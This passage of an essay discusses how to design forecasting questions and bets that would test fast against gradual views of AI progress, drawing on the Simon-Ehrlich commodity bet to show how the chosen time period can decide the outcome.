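"AI as Normal Technology" makes two testable predictions. One is that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans, particularly in teams, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. The other is that AI will not meaningfully outperform them at persuading people to act against their own interests. The first had some support in mid-2025, when Metaculus's professional forecasters beat its team of bots. An organizer could repeat that contest every year. But the paper gives its causal account priority over its predictions, so its authors could be wrong about both and still keep their thesis. It would be fair to ask them beforehand how much a loss would change their minds.

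Their plans for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which evaluates AI agents, suggest a better test. They want HAL to detect when agents cross capability thresholds for transforming particular fields, and they say that reaching these thresholds would test their claims about barriers outside the technology much more severely. A question could ask how much output in a field will rise within two years of agents crossing its threshold. If the fast side predicts a 50% rise and the gradual side 5%, the result would test both views. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, and that if they are wrong, they will probably be wrong wholesale. METR's figures for Anthropic raise the question of how much AI-driven acceleration they would count as recursive self-improvement. Unless they give a number, each side can interpret METR's report in its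 own way, as the participants in CSET's workshop did with other data.

A deliberate slowdown would make the comparison even harder. The fast forecasts assume there won't be one. Narayanan and Kapoor call their view as much a prescription as a prediction, and emphasize that people and institutions can shape how AI spreads. If governments or companies held AI back in 2027, the fast side could say its forecasts no longer applied, while the gradual side could say institutions were doing what they should.

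### How the choice of period can pick the winner

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon and the biologist Paul Ehrlich bet on whether a growing population would run short of resources. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten) and notionally bought $200 worth of each. If the total price, adjusted for inflation, was higher after ten years, Simon would pay them the difference, and if it was lower, they would pay him. The world's population grew by more than 800 million, but all five metals became cheaper in real terms. In 1990 Ehrlich sent Simon a check for $576.07.

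Simon's win was weaker evidence for his whole outlook, that human ingenuity overcomes scarcity, than many people took it to be. The bet started near the end of a boom in commodity prices. When researchers later replayed it over ten-year periods since 1900, they found that Ehrlich's side would have won more often than not. Some of the price changes also had little to do with population or ingenuity. The price of tin, for example, collapsed in 1985 when an international agreement to support it broke down.

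The bet was well written. It specified the goods, dates, inflation adjustment and payment, and nobody disputed who had won. But it covered only one period, and the same booms and recessions affected all five metals. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, five metals provide about as much evidence as 1.7 independent questions.

The choice of period matters just as much for AI. Suppose, using METR's figures for Anthropic, that the annual pace changed from 15 points to 29 exactly at the start of October 2025. The index would have risen by 18.5 points over the calendar year 2025 and by 29 over the twelve months from October 2025. In a bet on whether it would gain 22 points in a year, the gradual side would have won over the first period and the fast side over the second. Similarly, someone who checked the AI 2027 team's forecasts in January 2026 would have seen nine months of movement away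 from 2027, while someone who checked in November would have seen them moving back toward it.

An organizer can reduce this problem by asking the same one-year question again every quarter and publishing all the results. Some of the problem remains because the periods overlap. Four questions that start three months apart cover only 21 months in total.
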